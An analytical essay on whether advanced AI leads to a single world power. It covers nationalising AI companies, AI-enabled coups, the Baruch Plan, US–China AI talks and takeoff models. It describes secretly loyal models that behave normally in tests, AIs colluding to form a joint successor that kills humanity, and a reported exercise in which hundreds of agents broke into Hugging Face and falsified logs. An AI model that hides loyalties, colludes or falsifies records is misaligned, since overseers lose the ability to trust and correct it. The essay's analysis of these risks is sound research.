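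On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

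For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it. The Pentagon hasn't gained Claude's weights, a say in Anthropic's research or permission for the two uses it wanted, and it is giving up one of the best models available. It has shown other suppliers what may happen to them if they refuse its demands, which could give it more influence over them than over Anthropic.

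A licence would give the government more control, because a company that needs permission to train a model can't avoid the requirement by giving up a customer. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, says that the United States has no licensing system for advanced AI and no legal authority to halt it before it becomes too dangerous, but the Cato Institute warns that any president could take a model off the market on a whim. Both have a point, since no law was written for stopping a dangerous training run, but officials have many ways to hurt a company that ignores them. The Cato Institute goes too far in suggesting that companies can't turn to the courts, since Anthropic won one of its two cases.

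Some AI companies have asked for stricter rules. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, objected that large companies could afford to comply with such rules but start-ups couldn't. An Axios report, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. Even if Congress gave officials the power Amodei described, they could only stop a company's work, not tell it what to build.

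Since 2023, companies in China that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules mainly govern what chatbots tell people and exempt research models that the public can't use. The Chinese state also holds small stakes in some companies that give it special rights. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received a seat on the subsidiary's board. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people want Western governments to have similar "golden shares", with a veto when public safety is at risk.

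### One project and state ownership

A government could own five AI laboratories and still let them compete, so ownership alone would not merge them. It could also put private companies to work on one project without owning them, as the US did in the Manhattan Project. The US Army paid the chemical company DuPont its costs plus one dollar to build and run the project's plutonium reactors.

The US government could do the same with AI companies if they agreed. The Defense Production Act offers some protection from antitrust law to companies that cooperate under an approved agreement. But the Act doesn't let the government order researchers to stay. If many of them resigned, the government would have the weights and chips but not the people who knew how to train the next model.

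Nationalising companies against their will would be harder. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress can grant that authority. A 1916 law let President Wilson take over the railways from 1917 to 1920, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the materials for nuclear bombs government property.

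The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic might go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, more than a quarter of annual federal spending. Temporary control would cost less, and it might be enough if the government expected the decisive period to be short.

Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answers such proposals by saying that every technological revolution brings calls for central control. In early December 2026, the United States had no law to nationalise or merge its AI companies.

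The Chinese government would face few legal obstacles to merging the country's AI laboratories. It might still hesitate, because competition among those laboratories has helped them stay within months of the leading American ones.

### Should there be one project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some kind of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government. The Super Intelligence Force is very different from the project he envisioned.

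He argued that start-ups can't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that decisions about such a powerful weapon need an established chain of command. A single project could also pool the country's chips and researchers to gain a larger lead over China, then use some of that lead to make its AI safe. He would also rather trust a government with centuries-old checks and balances than the head of a company.

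Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers these arguments, covering racing, security and the abuse of power. It concludes, with much uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

Merging Western companies' AI efforts into one project would largely end racing between the companies, though teams within the project might still race. It would also end any useful competition between the companies, such as scrutinising one another's systems or trying to look more responsible. Forethought thinks regulation could prevent much of the harmful racing without a merger.

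Merging the American projects could greatly affect the race with China, since the United States has about five times China's computing performance in AI clusters. If four American companies split that computing power equally, each would have only a quarter more than a single Chinese project with all of China's chips. If progress is proportional to computing power and both sides start level, each separate company would be 1.2 months ahead after six months, while a merged project would be 4.8 months ahead. This estimate exaggerates the benefit of merging, since separate companies also learn from one another and many of those chips are used for other work.

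Forethought also lists several ways the lead could fail to grow. China might merge its own projects in response, speed up in other ways, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, pausing might be politically difficult even with time to spare.

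A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to government protection. It would also be a more attractive target, and spies might try to break in before its defences were ready. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep the technology from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal it. The government could also provide or require strong security at several separate companies.

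Another argument for a single project, which applies even without a race, is that each additional project is another chance for somebody to build an AI that escapes control. If four projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The companies use similar methods, so their risks wouldn't be independent, and the true difference between one project and four would be smaller. The benefit could also disappear if the merged project took more risks than any of the companies had.

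Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With several companies, outsiders can buy AI from whichever offers the best terms, and rival experts can notice if one company is doing something wrong. Companies also share their models because they would otherwise lose customers. A single project wouldn't need to sell its best models, and it would probably be closer to the government. Congress could limit what the project may do and require it to share access, but it would share only as long as that policy lasted.

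Companies can abuse power too. The head of a private laboratory is unelected, and Aschenbrenner is right that a government has checks that a company lacks. But those checks were designed for a government that has to work through large numbers of people.

Forethought's preference for several projects also depends on its estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent might reasonably accept a greater risk of tyranny if merging the projects would make such a catastrophe much less likely.

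Some of Forethought's proposals combine features of both arrangements. A central project could train and test the most advanced models, while private companies adapt them and sell access. Or several companies could keep training their own models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. The government could require the leading company to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, to keep it from getting too far ahead.

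### How a small group could seize a state

A ruler needs other people to fire guns, run ministries and collect taxes, and they can refuse. When right-wing soldiers took over Berlin in 1920, civil servants wouldn't carry out their orders and workers went on strike, so the coup collapsed within days. In Moscow in 1991, coup leaders wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit refused.

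Rulers need other people's cooperation, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard by replacing those people. The danger is greatest when only a few people control AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials, hackers and strategists.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to keep quiet, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that the plot stays secret is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If AI does so much of the work that the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 95 percent. Real people influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but it is much easier to find ten reliable conspirators than a thousand.

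The paper describes three ways a group could get AI to help. A head of state could openly require government and military AI to obey him personally, perhaps in the name of efficiency. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to serve that person while behaving normally in tests, and those models could pass the loyalty on when they help train their successors. Or a small group could have much better AI than everyone else and use it for hacking, planning, propaganda or weapons design.

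A merger could increase all three risks. It would leave fewer independent experts to discover a secret loyalty, and fewer competitors with AI good enough to resist. Safety precautions can have a similar effect. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. If the companies keep such models private, the public is safer from misuse by criminals, but people inside the companies have more powerful AI than anyone else.

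Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that governments require official AI systems to obey the law rather than any one leader. They also recommend that independent experts check models for secret loyalties. To prevent any single group from controlling most of the AI, they propose that several organisations have access to the most capable systems and that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier.

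Each of these measures can fail. A group that controls the weights may be able to train the refusals away. A president who takes emergency powers step by step may be able to claim that every order is legal. Auditors might miss a loyalty that an AI shows only in rare situations. And if many organisations have access to powerful AI, criminals have more places to steal it from.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes the first proposal look politically difficult. Anthropic's two prohibitions concerned surveillance and the use of force, where human refusals have often mattered most in coups. An order to overthrow the government wouldn't be a "lawful use", but the model, its developer or the person giving the order still has to judge what is lawful. Under the appeals court's reading, a developer that builds in its own limits can be a supply chain risk even if it means well. The Pentagon's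 worry is also reasonable, because a company that can decide what an army's AI will do has a dangerous amount of power.

AI can't yet patrol streets or guard prisons, so a group that took over the government's computers would still have to deal with millions of people and a large human army. This is a good argument that an AI-enabled coup isn't possible today, but it will weaken as armed forces buy more autonomous weapons. The AI might also keep power for itself, and conspirators who had replaced everyone who could refuse their orders would have no one left to stop it.

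### One authority at home, several in the world

Nationalising American AI companies wouldn't change the number of powers in the world. Companies that obey American courts aren't separate powers, and China would be just as able to resist American orders as before. A successful coup wouldn't change the number either, because the small group that seized the United States would gain its AI, army and nuclear weapons, but China and Russia would still have theirs.

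A government that controlled AI at home might still find it easier to dominate other countries, because it could forbid the technology sales that Davidson expected to help them catch up. A dictator would also have less reason than an elected president to worry that voters might oppose an attack on a rival.

Seizing AI companies could also weaken the country. Researchers might emigrate, allies might stop supplying the machines needed to make chips, and other governments might put their own AI programmes under stricter control. If the United States and China both took control of their AI projects, two governments would control dozens of projects, and neither government could give orders to the other.

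The two steps can also happen in the opposite order. A democracy could first come to dominate every other country, making the world unipolar while the democracy's government still answered to voters. A small group that then seized that state would rule all the others too.

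## Can many actors or many AI systems become a single power without one of them winning?

Many states could become a single power by agreement, without any of them conquering the others. They might form a world government, or sign a treaty and give someone the means to enforce it. AI systems might merge in a similar way, or might have had the same goals from the start. None of this requires a frontrunner, so a single power could emerge even if progress during takeoff were shared very evenly.

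In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton could contain "lots of independent minds", such as human ones. He was still looking for a good definition, but thought the idea had more to do with avoiding waste on a global scale than with being one mind. The minds could share a goal as loose as letting everyone pursue their own goals without coercion.

Bostrom later described a route that needs no government. Agents might adopt a moral code that requires them to favour others who follow it. Once enough of them have done so, the rest gain by joining. Suppose an actor loses 4 units a year by following the code, and gains 10 from the favours of others if they all follow it, 5 if half do, and so on in proportion. The actor then gains overall by joining once more than 40 percent of the others have joined. Below that share, members gain by leaving and the code collapses. An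 actor that needs others less and would gain at most 3 from their favours never has a reason to join. A great power whose AI and robots can make nearly everything at home may be in that position, and the code can't produce a singleton unless that power joins.

Bostrom also allows for a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same values. He would call the values and the people who share them an "agency" in a broad sense, but this stretches the word. If everyone agrees but nobody could stop a strong member that changed its mind, the world has several powers that happen to get along. A more useful test is whether the arrangement can stop a strong member from leaving. Within a single country, the American union had passed this test by 1865, and the Soviet Union failed it in 1991.

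### After a transition that nobody won

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a singleton might form after several powers have come through the transition to machine intelligence. One possibility is a second technological jump. If the first transition produced brain emulations, a later breakthrough in artificial intelligence might give one of the powers the decisive advantage that none had gained before, in which case the singleton would still form by one power winning.

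Bostrom also thinks digital minds could make very large organisations more efficient. Members of an organisation have their own aims, so managers have to spend effort supervising employees, and rulers have to watch their generals. Copies of one loyal mind might need much less supervision. Bostrom calls groups of such copies superorganisms, and they could grow far larger than today's firms or armies before size became a handicap. Competition might then leave only a few enormous blocs. But good coordination within each bloc doesn't give the last two a reason to merge.

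A treaty might give them one, since both would save the cost of wars and arms races. The parties would have to agree on how to divide these gains, and each would need to know that the other was keeping its word. Suppose a party gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if the others catch it. Cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least

G/(G + L).

If the gain from cheating on the treaty equals the loss from being caught, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain from secretly building superintelligence is 99 times the loss, inspectors have to catch 99 cheats out of 100. Bostrom suggests that AI could help with enforcement. The parties might jointly build an AI to uphold the treaty and give it enough power to do so. This would create a singleton, regardless of who had been ahead when they started.

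Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend is less clear in recent history. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. He also sets no date, so he could be right even if many powers survive for centuries after a takeoff.

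### The Baruch Plan

Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, and notes that both followed world wars. On 14 June 1946, the United States proposed a stronger body, the International Atomic Development Authority, in a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States, which had about nine bombs in mid-1946, would stop making them and dispose of its stockpile.

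Baruch started from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and an advisory board under David Lilienthal. The report proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have early warning and plants of their own, so the original design relied on a balance between states. Baruch added punishment for countries that broke the atomic rules, and permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their vetoes to protect themselves or others from it.

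The authority could have overruled great powers on the world's most destructive weapon, but not on taxes, borders or ordinary armies. It would have had inspectors but no troops, so if the Soviet Union had thrown the inspectors out, the other members would have had to decide whether to go to war. The plan would therefore have created at most a partial singleton, most obviously because the authority could not have forced a great power to obey.

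Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Gromyko's proposal also kept the veto, which was the Soviet Union's main protection at the UN because Soviet leaders expected the United States to win most votes there.

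The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the negotiations continued for a long time without success. The first Soviet reactor had started up five days before the vote.

A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific while the talks were going on. A follower that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept rules that would keep it behind. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire sees a similar difficulty today. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks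 on cooperation.

### Proposals for shared control of AI

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes a joint AI regulatory regime with China as the plan's linchpin.

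Kokotajlo explained the plan in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. All new AI chips would go to new data centres, and all new training and research would take place where monitors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could watch it. The operators would publish nearly everything they did there. Other data centres would only answer customers' requests, and these could remain private. Slow connections between their chips would make these centres very inefficient for training.

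Publication would help inspectors catch cheats and help companies in other countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo thinks if all the leading companies are in one country, they are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government can nationalise them. He wants leading projects in several countries, with courts, legislatures and outside scientists able to see how each AI is trained.

Under the plan, the parties would make new data centres easy to destroy, so that if one party quit, the others could destroy them and return everyone to roughly the chips they had at the start. Without this safeguard, a broken deal could lead to a much faster race than having no deal at all, because the world might build up ten or a hundred times its original computing power while the deal lasted. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times faster, and a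 hundred times makes it about ten times faster, which is roughly the square-root rule from the earlier example of the stolen model. If the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year with the original chips, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times as many.

Plan A is designed to fall well short of a singleton. The United States and China would each keep an army, nuclear weapons and the ability to withdraw, though withdrawing would have serious drawbacks. Weaker countries would have less choice. If the two powers jointly controlled the supply of chips, India, for example, could be subject to rules it couldn't refuse. The United States and China would still be two powers, because they could rule others only while they agreed. But as long as they did agree, India might notice little difference from being ruled by one.

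A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement questions whether private companies would survive such a deal. The commenter doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and thinks a government that didn't believe in it would have no reason to make a deal with China. If so, Plan A might end up as two state projects that inspect each other.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead and that verification might leak sensitive information. A ban like this needs more power over outsiders than an agreement to share reactors or ideas, because one country that refuses to join could make it fail. If its members had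 lasting power to force every country to comply, and no member could leave, they would have formed something very close to a singleton, even if they controlled little else.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that the first project to develop AGI will evolve into a world government. It therefore favours having a coalition of democracies run that project, under an arrangement that expires on a set date. The members would have fixed shares of the votes, and countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits. This is the closest of these proposals to a singleton. But only the members would have to agree to it, and to everyone else it might look much like one side winning. The members would also have to renegotiate once the AGI existed, when the country hosting the data centres might no longer feel bound by its share of the votes.

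### What the United States and China have agreed

Actual diplomacy is much more modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that after the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely example was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He thought both governments would first need rules requiring their own major AI companies to report serious incidents.

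On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

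VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

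None of this gives anybody authority over either government. The Baruch Plan would have gone much further by creating an authority with inspectors. An incident channel may even help keep the world multipolar, because it makes an accidental war between the two powers less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and stayed rivals for nearly three more decades.

Other countries have begun to form groups around the two powers. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, and 37 members of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. Both groups are loose, and Kazakhstan belongs to both.

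### AI systems that act together

AI systems might become a single power without any government agreeing to it. Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) predicts that most of the advanced AIs in a takeoff will be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most users will run copies of a few models, and competitors will imitate whatever works. If one of these AIs has dangerous goals, most of the others probably have them too. The first advanced model could then matter as much as it would in a local takeoff, even if thousands of organisations owned copies of it.

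Copies of an AI system with identical weights don't necessarily share a goal. They do if they all aim for the world to contain more proofs of theorems, but they are rivals if each aims to get a high score for itself. Copies also receive different instructions, keep different memories and may undergo further training by different owners. However, each copy can predict quite well how the others will reason, which gives them an advantage over human conspirators.

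AIs with different goals might still bargain. Suppose one AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a war against another, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything they both want. If the total is 100, the stronger AI can expect 56 from fighting and the weaker one 24. If they instead build a joint successor that divides everything 70 to 30 between their goals, both do better.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) explains why states often miss such deals. Each has a reason to bluff about its strength, and neither can be sure the other will keep the bargain once the balance of power shifts. AIs could avoid both problems if they could read one another's intentions directly. Nobody can yet reliably work out a model's goals from its weights, so two AIs might trust each other no more than governments do.

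In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs make such a deal. Neither has the goals its makers intended. They design a joint successor called Consensus-1, and both governments install it because they believe it will keep the peace. It later kills nearly all of humanity. The AIs thus form a singleton without either defeating the other, and both governments lose, though each had refused to let the other win. The story depends on the AIs being able to verify their bargain, which *AI 2027* assumes rather than demonstrates.

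There is some evidence that AI agents can act together on a large scale. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

So hundreds of agents can join in an attack that their developer never intended. But these agents all ran on one company's models and took part in the same exercise, so they probably had similar aims. Agents with similar aims can work together without giving up anything they want, while the two AIs in a merger would have to compromise. The incident makes collusion among copies more believable, but it is weak evidence that rival companies' AIs would merge, or that such a group would stay together once it had something to divide.

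### Should anyone want a singleton?

Bostrom's case for a singleton is that independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems. They might keep building more dangerous weapons because each fears falling behind. One might gain a decisive advantage and take nearly everything, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Competition might also favour beings that are good at spreading but have lives nobody would want.

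One of Bostrom's examples comes from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models a race to colonise space. The colonists who spend the most on speed reach new resources first. Their descendants do the same, and they use much of what they reach to travel faster. Each colonist would gain if everybody slowed down, but anyone who slows down alone falls behind. Bostrom concludes that a singleton could prevent this waste.

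Hanson nevertheless prefers competition to a world government. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018), he worries that a single government could choose a policy that ends civilisation, leaving nobody outside its reach to carry on. Suppose each government has a 1 percent chance each year of making a fatal mistake. A world government would then have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. With ten independent states whose mistakes harm only themselves, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero.

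But if a mistake by any one of the ten can kill everyone, the risk is nearly 10 percent a year, and hardly any such world would last a century. Hanson's argument is therefore persuasive about bad economic policies but much less persuasive about engineered plagues or an AI that escapes control. People who disagree about singletons may do so because they disagree about how far the worst mistakes would spread.

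Bostrom accepts much of Hanson's concern. When a state stagnates today, its people can emigrate, better ideas can arrive from abroad, and a more successful neighbour can overtake or invade it. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, but it might still split into factions, or its AIs might diverge as their owners retrain them. Either could be its subjects' best hope of change. Strict surveillance and identical, loyal AIs would make a split less likely, but they would also make mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies so that some could learn from the failures of others, but those societies could differ only as long as the singleton let them.

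## How well does the answer to one question predict the answer to the other?

Two questions can be distinct and still have correlated answers. Tall people aren't always heavy, but anyone who has to guess a stranger's weight would like to know their height. To see how much the answer about locality helps in guessing the outcome, we can split the probability of a unipolar outcome into two parts:

P(unipolar) = P(local) · P(unipolar | local) + P(global) · P(unipolar | global).

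The vertical bar means "if", so P(unipolar | local) is the probability that a single power ends up in control if the takeoff is local.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a takeoff has a 40 percent chance of being local, and that the chance of ending with a single power is 60 percent if it is local and 20 percent if it is global. The overall chance of a single power is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36 percent. If spies become better at stealing the leader's model after the leader has pulled far ahead, and this halves the 60 percent to 30, the overall chance falls to 24 percent, even though a local takeoff is as likely as before.

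| | Before the leaks | After the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a unipolar outcome if the takeoff is local | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Chance of a unipolar outcome if the takeoff is global | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance of a unipolar outcome overall | 36 percent | 24 percent |
| Chance that the takeoff was local if the outcome is unipolar | 67 percent | 50 percent |

Learning that the takeoff will be local raises the chance of a single power from 36 to 60 percent before the leaks, but only from 24 to 30 percent after them. If local and global takeoffs were equally likely to end with a single power, learning which kind was coming would not change that chance.

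People tend to neglect the chance that a global takeoff ends with a single power. Most takeoffs in this example are global, so raising that chance by one percentage point adds more to the total probability of a unipolar outcome than raising the chance for local takeoffs by one point. If the chance for global takeoffs rose from 20 to 40 percent, the total before the leaks would be 48 percent. RAND found that one bloc's economic lead can compound however many AI companies each bloc has, which is a reason not to set this chance near zero, though a rich bloc may still be unable to give the other one orders.

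### Lag, attack and defence

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, is a detailed attempt to work out what the probability of a unipolar outcome depends on. They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum for comments, and it doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's profile *Simon Goldstein* lists a journal for another of his papers but not for this one.

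One model is about how likely a unipolar outcome is if at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. The contenders are AIs that act on their own, and an outcome is unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future. The model doesn't cover a human government that uses obedient AI to rule the world.

In the simplest version, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second builds a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence yet, and always fails against one that has. Suppose each AI's takeoff lasts for a time *T*, and the second begins a time *l* after the first. The attack is ready at *T* + *a* and the defence at *l* + *T* + *d*. Since *T* appears on both sides, it cancels, which leaves the condition for a successful attack that came up earlier in connection with nuclear deterrence:

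a < l + d.

The length of the takeoff therefore makes no difference by itself, but in practice a faster takeoff would probably change the other three times too.

In the model, only the lag *l* measures how local the takeoff is. If the lag is 15 days, and an attack takes 30 days to prepare but a defence takes only 3, the leader attacks too late. But if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader wins even if the lag is one hour. The length of the lag therefore doesn't determine by itself whether there is a single winner.

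In one of the draft's examples, someone expects the lag to be months and the attack and defence to take days. This person is 92 percent confident that the attack will take less time than the lag or less time than the defence. Either is enough for the leader to win, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 percent. In the remaining 8 percent of cases, the attack takes longest and the outcome can go either way. The inputs are made up to show how the method works, so the result isn't a forecast.

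Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that both of these conditions are likely, using evidence from computer security. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The defender may have the advantage when both invest heavily, because it can then find and repair nearly every flaw.

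Later versions of the model make a unipolar outcome less likely. If an AI isn't sure it is first, it has to worry that somebody will attack it while it prepares its own attack. More rivals also make a complete victory harder. A leader with a 92 percent chance against each of five rivals would beat all five only about 66 percent of the time if the chances were independent. If the rivals all had the same weaknesses, the chances wouldn't be independent and the leader would be more likely to beat all five, so the draft suggests that a greater variety of AIs would favour a multipolar outcome.

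They don't reach an overall probability, but they conclude that policies could make a multipolar outcome more likely, for example by improving defences or making a failed attack worse for the attacker. They tentatively prefer this outcome because they think it would be safer. If each AI had a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, a single ruling AI probably wouldn't share them, but about ten out of a hundred competing AIs would. They admit that humanity might not survive a long war among the hundred AIs.

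In one example, the outcome changes while the lead stays the same. An attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 50, but the rival is 51 days behind, so its defence is ready on day 101 and the leader wins by a day. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take half as long again, the attack takes 150 days and the rival's defence is ready after 126, so the leader no longer wins.

The model is less useful for conflicts between nuclear-armed states, which can deter an attack without being able to block it. The draft also assumes that the AIs can't bargain to avoid fighting, and it acknowledges that bargaining would favour a multipolar outcome.

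### Does a shared takeoff turn local anyway?

Perhaps the distinction between local takeoffs and unipolar outcomes doesn't matter in practice. Suppose ten projects start level, but one is slightly better at research. It improves its AI slightly faster, the better AI makes it even better at research, and by the end it is far ahead of the other nine. If this usually happens, most takeoffs that begin as global will end as local.

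How far ahead the leader gets depends on whether its advantage in research grows. Suppose its ability always grows at a rate 10 percent higher than a follower's. By the time the follower has become 1,000 times as capable, the leader has become about 2,000 times as capable. The follower takes 10 percent longer to reach each level, so if the leader's takeoff lasts two years, the follower finishes about ten weeks later. A small fixed advantage compounds, but not into the kind of lead people usually associate with a local takeoff.

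The lead in ability becomes much larger if progress speeds up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", where the AI becomes the main source of its own further improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. If the project starts six months ahead of its rival, it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. If it starts only one month ahead, the rival is already two months past the crossover by then and reaches strong superintelligence a month later. In both cases the gap in ability widens but the gap in time stays the same, as it did in Kokotajlo's model when every project kept its ideas to itself.

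Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an accelerating takeoff doesn't help the leader, because in their model only timing decides whether an attack succeeds. This is hard to accept when the leader's AI is vastly better than its rival's, since such an AI could presumably prepare an attack faster. They acknowledge that their claim would fail if the chance of victory depended on relative capability.

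Issa Rice, whose wiki catalogues views on AI takeoff, writes in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* that a decisive strategic advantage without a big lead in AI is "a little weird to think about" and probably unstable, because whoever had the advantage could soon gain the lead as well. For instance, a state that could overrule every other state could take their chips and shut down their AI projects, leaving them unable to keep up.

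Suppose Rice and the compounding argument are both right. If half of the global takeoffs in the earlier example turned local before the end, and none of the others produced a single power, 70 percent of takeoffs would be local. If 60 percent of local takeoffs still led to a single power, the chance of a unipolar outcome would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Every unipolar outcome would then come from a takeoff that was local by the end, but 40 percent of local takeoffs would still end with several powers. Neither argument shows that a leader can overcome nuclear deterrence or keep its own government from taking over.

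Both arguments also depend on when during the takeoff we look. If a takeoff counts as local whenever somebody gets far ahead before it ends, we may not know whether it is local until it is almost over. The closeness of several companies in 2026 shouldn't count too heavily as evidence for a multipolar world, because small early leads can compound. Leaks and published research counteract this by helping the companies that are behind more than the leader.

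Rice shows at most that the holder of a decisive advantage *could* get far ahead in AI. A coalition that agreed to ban the development of superintelligence might instead use its power to enforce the ban on everyone, including its own members. The world would then be unipolar while the ban held, without anyone pulling far ahead in AI.

### When control comes first

In Rice's argument, a ruler's power produces the lead in AI. The ruler closes or absorbs competing projects, so later progress is concentrated in the one project left. Local takeoff and a unipolar outcome would then occur together, even though the lead hadn't caused the control.

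The order of events matters to anyone who hopes to prevent a single power by keeping AI projects evenly matched. With the original invented figures, 24 of 100 imagined worlds have a local takeoff and end with a single power. If the single power arose before the takeoff in 10 of those 24, keeping projects evenly matched beforehand could have prevented that outcome in at most 14. Preventing it in the other 10 might have required better limits on governments.

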